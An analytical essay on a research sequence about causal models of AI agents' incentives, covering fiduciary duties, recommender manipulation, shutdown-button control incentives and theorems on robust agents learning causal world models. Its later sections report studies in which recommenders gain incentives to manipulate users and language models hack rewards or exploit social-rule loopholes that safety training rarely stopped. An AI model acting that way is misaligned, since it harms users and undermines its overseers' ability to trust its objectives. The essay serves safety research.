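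This answers the objection that the duties are logically incompatible. The financial part of the reply is weaker, because it fails whenever the profit from disloyalty exceeds the expected penalty. Their technical suggestion for ranked principals is stronger. It is to optimise for the higher-ranked group first, and consider the lower-ranked group only when choosing among the options that remain.

### Where Benthall locates the danger

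Benthall's earlier writing on AI risk is more sceptical than the sequence he later signed. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a machine rapidly improves its own intelligence and takes control of the world. Bostrom models the growth of intelligence I as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too:

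dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d), with all four constants positive.

As I increases, the growth rate settles towards a/c, so intelligence grows roughly in a straight line and there is no explosion.

He then argues that prediction, an essential skill, is likely to have high recalcitrance. A system that learns by Bayesian inference can improve its accuracy only until its calculations are perfect, and its speed only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior beliefs, because by definition they do not come from data. Any further improvement requires better data or more hardware, which the system must get from the outside world. Benthall infers that regulators of hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than algorithm designers do.

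He rightly calls this "not a decisive argument". A system could start far below the ceiling, and the paper does not estimate how far, or how quickly data and hardware become harder to get. The claim about priors is also less restrictive than it sounds. Benthall and Shekman later point out that training on other tasks can supply the prior for a new one, so in practice a system with enough data can improve its prior.

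By contrast, Everitt and colleagues write in the sequence's opening post that artificial agents are widely considered the primary existential threat from AGI-level technology. They warn that misaligned agents might be actively adversarial, since accumulating influence helps with many goals. The two positions are compatible, because the post does not rely on an intelligence explosion and the 2017 paper does not deny that many goals would give a system reason to seek more intelligence. But the emphasis has clearly changed, and neither text shows whether Benthall changed his mind or simply signed a group statement.

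His work in between treats organisations as the source of the danger. In the 2021 conference paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems*, Benthall and Goldenfein propose an "attention coop" whose members would jointly control the data flowing in and out. The reason, according to the abstract in AIES's *Paper session 3* (2021), is that an AI can't be more ethical than the aims of the organisation or other social system running it, and that the main aim at present is shareholder value. The fiduciary article repeats the point about purpose and proposes a legal way to change that purpose.

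### Traces in the sequence

Several passages in the opening post would fit an author with these interests. Everitt and colleagues say that intent matters when people assign legal responsibility, and they hope that causal models will help regulators decide what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. They include organisations among agents and ask when a system of agents becomes a "meta-agent". They also mention that human rights protect agency, and worry that social media algorithms distract users from their long-term goals.

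The passages on regulators and legal responsibility are the most likely to reflect Benthall's influence, because they are closest to his work. But each is a single sentence that many people writing about AI safety in 2023 could have written. The passages on fairness and manipulated users are less likely to reflect his influence. *Agent Incentives*, which Everitt and colleagues published in 2021 without Benthall, already used its results to evaluate the safety and fairness of AI systems, and Farquhar and colleagues had written about protecting users' preferences in 2022.

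The opening post mentions neither fiduciary duties nor contextual integrity, and it uses none of the concepts Benthall developed in his dissertation, which counts against a large influence. Everitt and colleagues also differ from Benthall in their attitude to users. They prefer helping people to help themselves, partly because it is less paternalistic, while Benthall and Shekman are willing to consider an adviser that corrects its clients' impatience by being more patient on their behalf.

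The evidence of influence in the other direction is firmer, but there isn't much of it. Benthall and Shekman cite *Agent Incentives* as formal work on the "strategic value of information" and its importance for alignment. That phrase is Benthall's own, from the definition of data games, so he evidently saw his colleagues' results as contributing to a question he had been asking since at least 2018. The citation is one sentence in a discussion of disclosure and confidentiality. The acknowledgements list fourteen people and several seminars, but not the working group.

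### The Zmeta case

The two bodies of work differ mainly in where they start. A causal influence diagram needs a utility before anyone can test it for incentives. When Ward and colleagues discuss objectives that go wrong, they compare the stated objective with what the designers intended. The fiduciary procedure lets people challenge those intentions too, by first establishing who the principals are and later what standard of care applies.

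Benthall and Shekman illustrate this with Zmeta, a hypothetical social media company on trial for breach of fiduciary duty after its service turns out to be addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that the company acted in good faith because engagement is a sign of what users are interested in. The court might instead apply a "prudent user rule", based on research into addiction and well-being. Under that rule, treating engagement as a stand-in for users' best interests would be negligent.

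If Zmeta's designers wanted engagement and got it, there was no reward hacking, because the system did what they intended. An incentive diagram would still help by showing that the system could gain clicks by changing users' preferences. A path-specific objective would remove that incentive, but the recommender would still maximise clicks from users as they were, including those already addicted. To find that this breaches a duty, the court needs to know more than the diagram shows, namely that Zmeta owes its users loyalty and care, and what a prudent company would have known about addiction.

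The fiduciary procedure also has a gap, which the group's methods could help fill. Suppose the court orders Zmeta to replace clicks with an objective that seems more loyal to users, their answers to a weekly survey about their well-being. The posts a user sees could affect those answers without improving the user's life, perhaps by putting them in a good mood just before the survey. The graph again has a path from the system's decision through the user's mood to the system's score, so the new objective may give the system an incentive to manipulate the users it is supposed to serve.

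## How readers and later research responded

The response on the forum was modest. Discussion under the posts was mostly between a single reader and either Everitt or Jonathan Richens, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote three of the posts. Benthall doesn't appear in the exchanges described below. Later researchers have built mainly on the group's technical papers, and few have put them to practical use. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) find that the theory of causal games has advanced far but applications remain limited, partly because people struggle to understand and implement such models.

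### Who chooses the variables

A reader of the second post objected that something has to divide the world into variables before anyone can ask what causes what. People mostly divide it the same way, but an AI might not. Everitt replied that the variables are a frame of reference, and that each must come with a way to measure it and a way to set it. Once those are fixed, anyone who runs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results.

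The reader replied with the example of a sprinkler that should run only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube and returns a week later to find the grass dead. The cube's paint was a fine mixture of red and blue, which looked violet to the owner but not to the sprinkler's sensor. Everitt agreed that causality is "frame dependent", because the owner and the sensor had been measuring different variables under one name. He thought that careful testing usually solves this problem, though perhaps not with a superintelligent system, and that natural language has the same problem.

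That is a fair defence of causal models as a language for talking about AI. It helps less when a designer wants to build a variable such as "the user's preferences" into an objective, because the system's variable then has to match what people mean by that phrase. How serious this problem is depends on whether AI systems come to divide up the world much as people do, a question the reader connected with John Wentworth's "natural abstraction hypothesis". Experiments on trained systems could help settle that question, but a causal graph can't, because it takes the variables as given.

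Another reader disputed the claim that every correlation comes from causal influence, arguing that two computers at opposite ends of the universe could both print the digits of pi. Their outputs would always match even though neither affects the other. Richens replied that this isn't a statistical correlation. If each program is certain to print a particular digit, the probability of both digits is 1, the product of their individual probabilities, so the outputs are independent. If the programs instead print identical random strings, someone must have copied the string from a common source.

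The reader had meant probability in another sense, as the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know the digits. Everitt accepted that such cases might have a common "logical" cause, and said that nobody yet knew how to formalise one. So the claim holds for ordinary statistics but not for uncertainty about what a computation will produce. Copies of one AI model are less of a problem, because the training that produced them is an ordinary common cause.

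### Covert influence

Ward and colleagues defined manipulation as intentional and covert influence. One reader doubted that anyone could define "covert" without appealing to social norms, which the reader considered arbitrary. The reader said that any post might play on the biases or emotions of the wrong person, and suggested defining manipulation as intrusion across a person's "Markov blanket", a statistical boundary between the person's internal states and the outside world.

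Everitt pointed out that all information crosses that boundary, because everything a person reads changes their brain. He used "covert influence" to mean, roughly, influence that bypasses rational deliberation. He also said that designers don't train recommenders to avoid covert means, which may be the easiest way to get reward, and that the post did not assume recommenders are trained to be covert.

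This explains why a recommender might manipulate people, but it doesn't supply the definition the reader wanted. Someone still has to say which effects on a user bypass deliberation. Contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that Benthall works with, suggests another answer, which Everitt did not use. On this view, the standard depends on norms, but the norms are not arbitrary. For example, people may tell a counselling app that they are lonely so that it can help them. If the operator uses this to predict when they are most likely to buy something, it breaks the norms under which they confided. The theory covers flows of information, though, and a recommender could exploit a bias that everyone shares without knowing anything private about the user. Settling the dispute would require a definition that different people could apply to the same cases with the same results.

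### Incentives that neither part has

The most serious doubts came before the sequence, from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Asked about the group's research in an online question session in 2021, he supported applying this kind of analysis to real systems but raised three concerns. He thought most systems worth deploying would have some problematic control incentives, so a test for them would not work as a filter. Researchers would also need to know in much more detail how a system responds to its incentives. Finally, the method seemed to miss important cases, such as when one agent predicts the world and a second chooses whatever actions the first predicts will turn out well. The pair has an incentive to manipulate the world, but this is hard to express in the formalism.

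Ryan Carey largely agreed on the facts but was more hopeful. He did not expect to remove every control incentive, but for particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, he wanted to prove either how to remove the incentive or why that was impossible under realistic assumptions. He also wanted finer measures that show which action brings about which outcome. He conceded that the group had not engaged much with safety in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's doctorates.

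Carey also mentioned work on "side-effect incentives", apparently an early form of the impact incentives in his thesis. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also covers impact incentives, and its current version is a journal-length extension of *Agent Incentives*. In another reply, the group said that models with several agents would handle the case of the predictor and its partner.

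The fourth post revisits the problem using an "actor-critic" system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The critic is trained to predict accurately the reward each action will bring, and the actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. In the earlier recommender example, the critic would learn to predict clicks 50 per cent of the time for the gentle post and 80 per cent for the angry one, so the actor would show the angry post.

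The graphical test finds no incentive to make the user angry when it is applied to the actor and the critic separately. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and no path to that prediction passes through the user's mood. The critic's utility depends on the user's mood, but the critic can't affect it. Yet the whole system behaves as if it wanted clicks, because if angry posts began to put users off, the critic would learn to make lower predictions for them and the actor would switch to the gentle post.

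In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) solve this puzzle for a system that takes one action. They prove that a simpler model, with a single agent whose utility is the reward itself, is a valid abstraction of the actor and the critic. This means that each intervention in the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one that gives a matching result. In the simple model, the path runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward, so the test detects the incentive.

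This comes close to answering the third concern Christiano raised five years earlier. It also makes a graph with no incentive in it less reassuring. The single-agent theorem is still correct, but a modeller who applies its test to each component may wrongly conclude that the whole system has no incentive.

### When a group becomes an agent

The opening post asked when a system of agents becomes a "meta-agent", and Hammond, its second author, later had part of an answer. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if one can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. They leave aside whether the members share intentions or even know about each other.

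This alone would be too easy to satisfy, because anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and such a description predicts nothing. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They prove that, under a technical condition on how the two models correspond, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule whatever happens around it.

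Their main illustration is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens vote on how much their country should pollute, and each cares about both national and worldwide pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as a single agent with a utility function. They compared their prediction errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original outcome.

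| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

With the first two methods, a country behaves much like one agent. With a random dictator, the agent model does worse than the baseline. Such a country might still be an agent, because the neural network that translated citizens' preferences into national ones may have failed to learn a translation that exists. The comparison also favours the first method, since the researchers assumed that changing citizens' preferences alters only one part of a country's utility function, which they knew to be true only for that method. They present the simulation as a proof of concept. They leave a theory of when collective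 agency will emerge to future work, so the operator of many interacting AI systems can't yet use their framework to predict it.

### The missing post and its theorem

When a reader asked where to find the unpublished sixth post, Everitt said that its content would come largely from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The paper examines what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes.

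Their agent makes one decision. Its regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. The environment changes through local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The changes can also be random mixtures of these, and the agent knows which mixture applies. Suppose that for every such mixture σ its policy satisfies

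E[U | agent's policy, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ.

If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the whole causal network upstream of its utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. If δ is small, they determine an approximation whose errors are at most proportional to δ, though some weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these changes.

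The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system must say whether a patient is ill, without seeing any symptoms, and scores 1 if it is right. An experimenter gives the patient clean water, after which 70 per cent of patients are healthy. The experimenter then leaves the patient alone with probability q and otherwise infects them, so the chance that the patient is healthy is 0.7q. The best answer switches from "ill" to "healthy" when this passes one half, at q = 5/7. An observer who sees only the switch can recover the probability, because 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. A similar procedure with dirty water might give 0.1, and the difference would show that water affects illness. (The probabilities are from a worked example by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*; the medical story is only illustrative.)

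The theorem has two formal assumptions. First, the decision must not affect utility by changing the environment, which allows diagnosis but rules out most of what people call acting in the world. Second, some change in the environment must alter the best policy, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting expected utility.

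The robustness requirement is much stronger than either assumption, because the agent has to cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model.

A detailed review on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls the result a real advance but makes two objections, one of which is that real agents must detect a change through their senses, while the paper's agent is told of it directly. Richens agreed that this was unnatural but replied, seemingly correctly, that adapting without being told is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must have learned at least as much.

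The other objection is to the phrase "world model". The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains a separate model of the world and consults it when it decides. Richens and his co-authors later conceded the same point about a related theorem, so the dispute is largely about the name. Only a study of the agent's internal computations could show whether it uses such a model.

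The theorem also leaves open the question of systems that pursue the wrong goals even though their rewards were correct, which Ward and colleagues had promised to discuss in the sixth post. Richens and Everitt take the utility as given and ask what an agent needs to know to pursue it, so a system could still understand its environment perfectly and use that understanding for a goal its designers didn't want.

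In slides he presented in May 2024, Everitt listed robust agents' ability to understand harm and manipulation as a consequence of his result with Richens. This goes further than their proof, because the recovered network can be used to answer questions about interventions, but not the counterfactual questions on which harm depends.

### Later theorems

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the more restrictive of the formal assumptions, so their theorem covers agents whose actions change the environment, such as a factory robot that moves tools. They also identify conditions under which an observer could use one robust agent to recover the full causal model and then derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment. The algorithm in their shorter, earlier paper is not yet a practical tool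 because it needs an agent that always acts optimally and an observer who already knows the agent's utility function.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new environments. Their agent can observe everything, and it receives goals made up of as many as n steps. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. By offering it choices between two goals and seeing which it pursues, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

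√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If the true probability is one half and the agent does 90 per cent as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500. An optimal agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Richens and colleagues also show that handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. If two features of the world change at the same time, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing which of them influences the other.

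Three papers continued this work in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* addresses agents that can't see everything, a case the 2025 theorem left open. *What Capable Agents Must Know* is part of the same search for knowledge that competent agents need. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* reverses the approach by giving a planner the causal model from the start. The planner treats an unknown change in its environment as an intervention, tracks which change has probably occurred, and can still use a standard planning method.

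### Do the graphs predict behaviour?

None of these theorems establishes how often a trained system acts on an incentive that its graph permits. Two recent experiments are relevant to this question, although neither was designed to test a causal diagram.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a language model to earn "Love" reactions from users as well as to be safe and helpful. Messages that had received this reaction often ended with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and the model learned to copy them. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent when the researchers gave the reactions moderate weight. It rose to 2.8 per cent when they gave them more weight, and only that version of the model produced repeated goodbyes.

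Both versions would have the same graph of the objective, so researchers could have used it to foresee the problem but not to tell which version would have it badly. The experiment also reveals a weakness in one of the group's remedies. *Agent Incentives* had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, so that the recommender gains nothing by changing the user. The experiment also used a model of users' reactions to supply the reward, and the language model exploited that model's mistakes without having to change any user's preferences.

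*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends the question to social rules. The researchers took rules whose loopholes had been closed, removed the fixes, and built simulated environments from the original versions. Models trained on reward found strategies that followed the letter of the rules but defeated their purpose. The models' safety training rarely stopped them, because nothing in the task looked harmful. Self-criticism, changes to the training and fixes written by language models often closed only the shallow loopholes. This fits the fifth post's warning that a safeguard can make an exploit harder while leaving the incentive in place.

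Both experiments support the idea that training finds unintended routes to reward. Neither tests the group's more specific claim that removing the path through a user's preferences makes a system less manipulative. To test that, researchers could train the same recommender with an ordinary objective and with a path-specific one, and measure how much users' preferences shift under each. Ward and colleagues left that question to future work, and noted that answering it may first require a better way to measure human agency.
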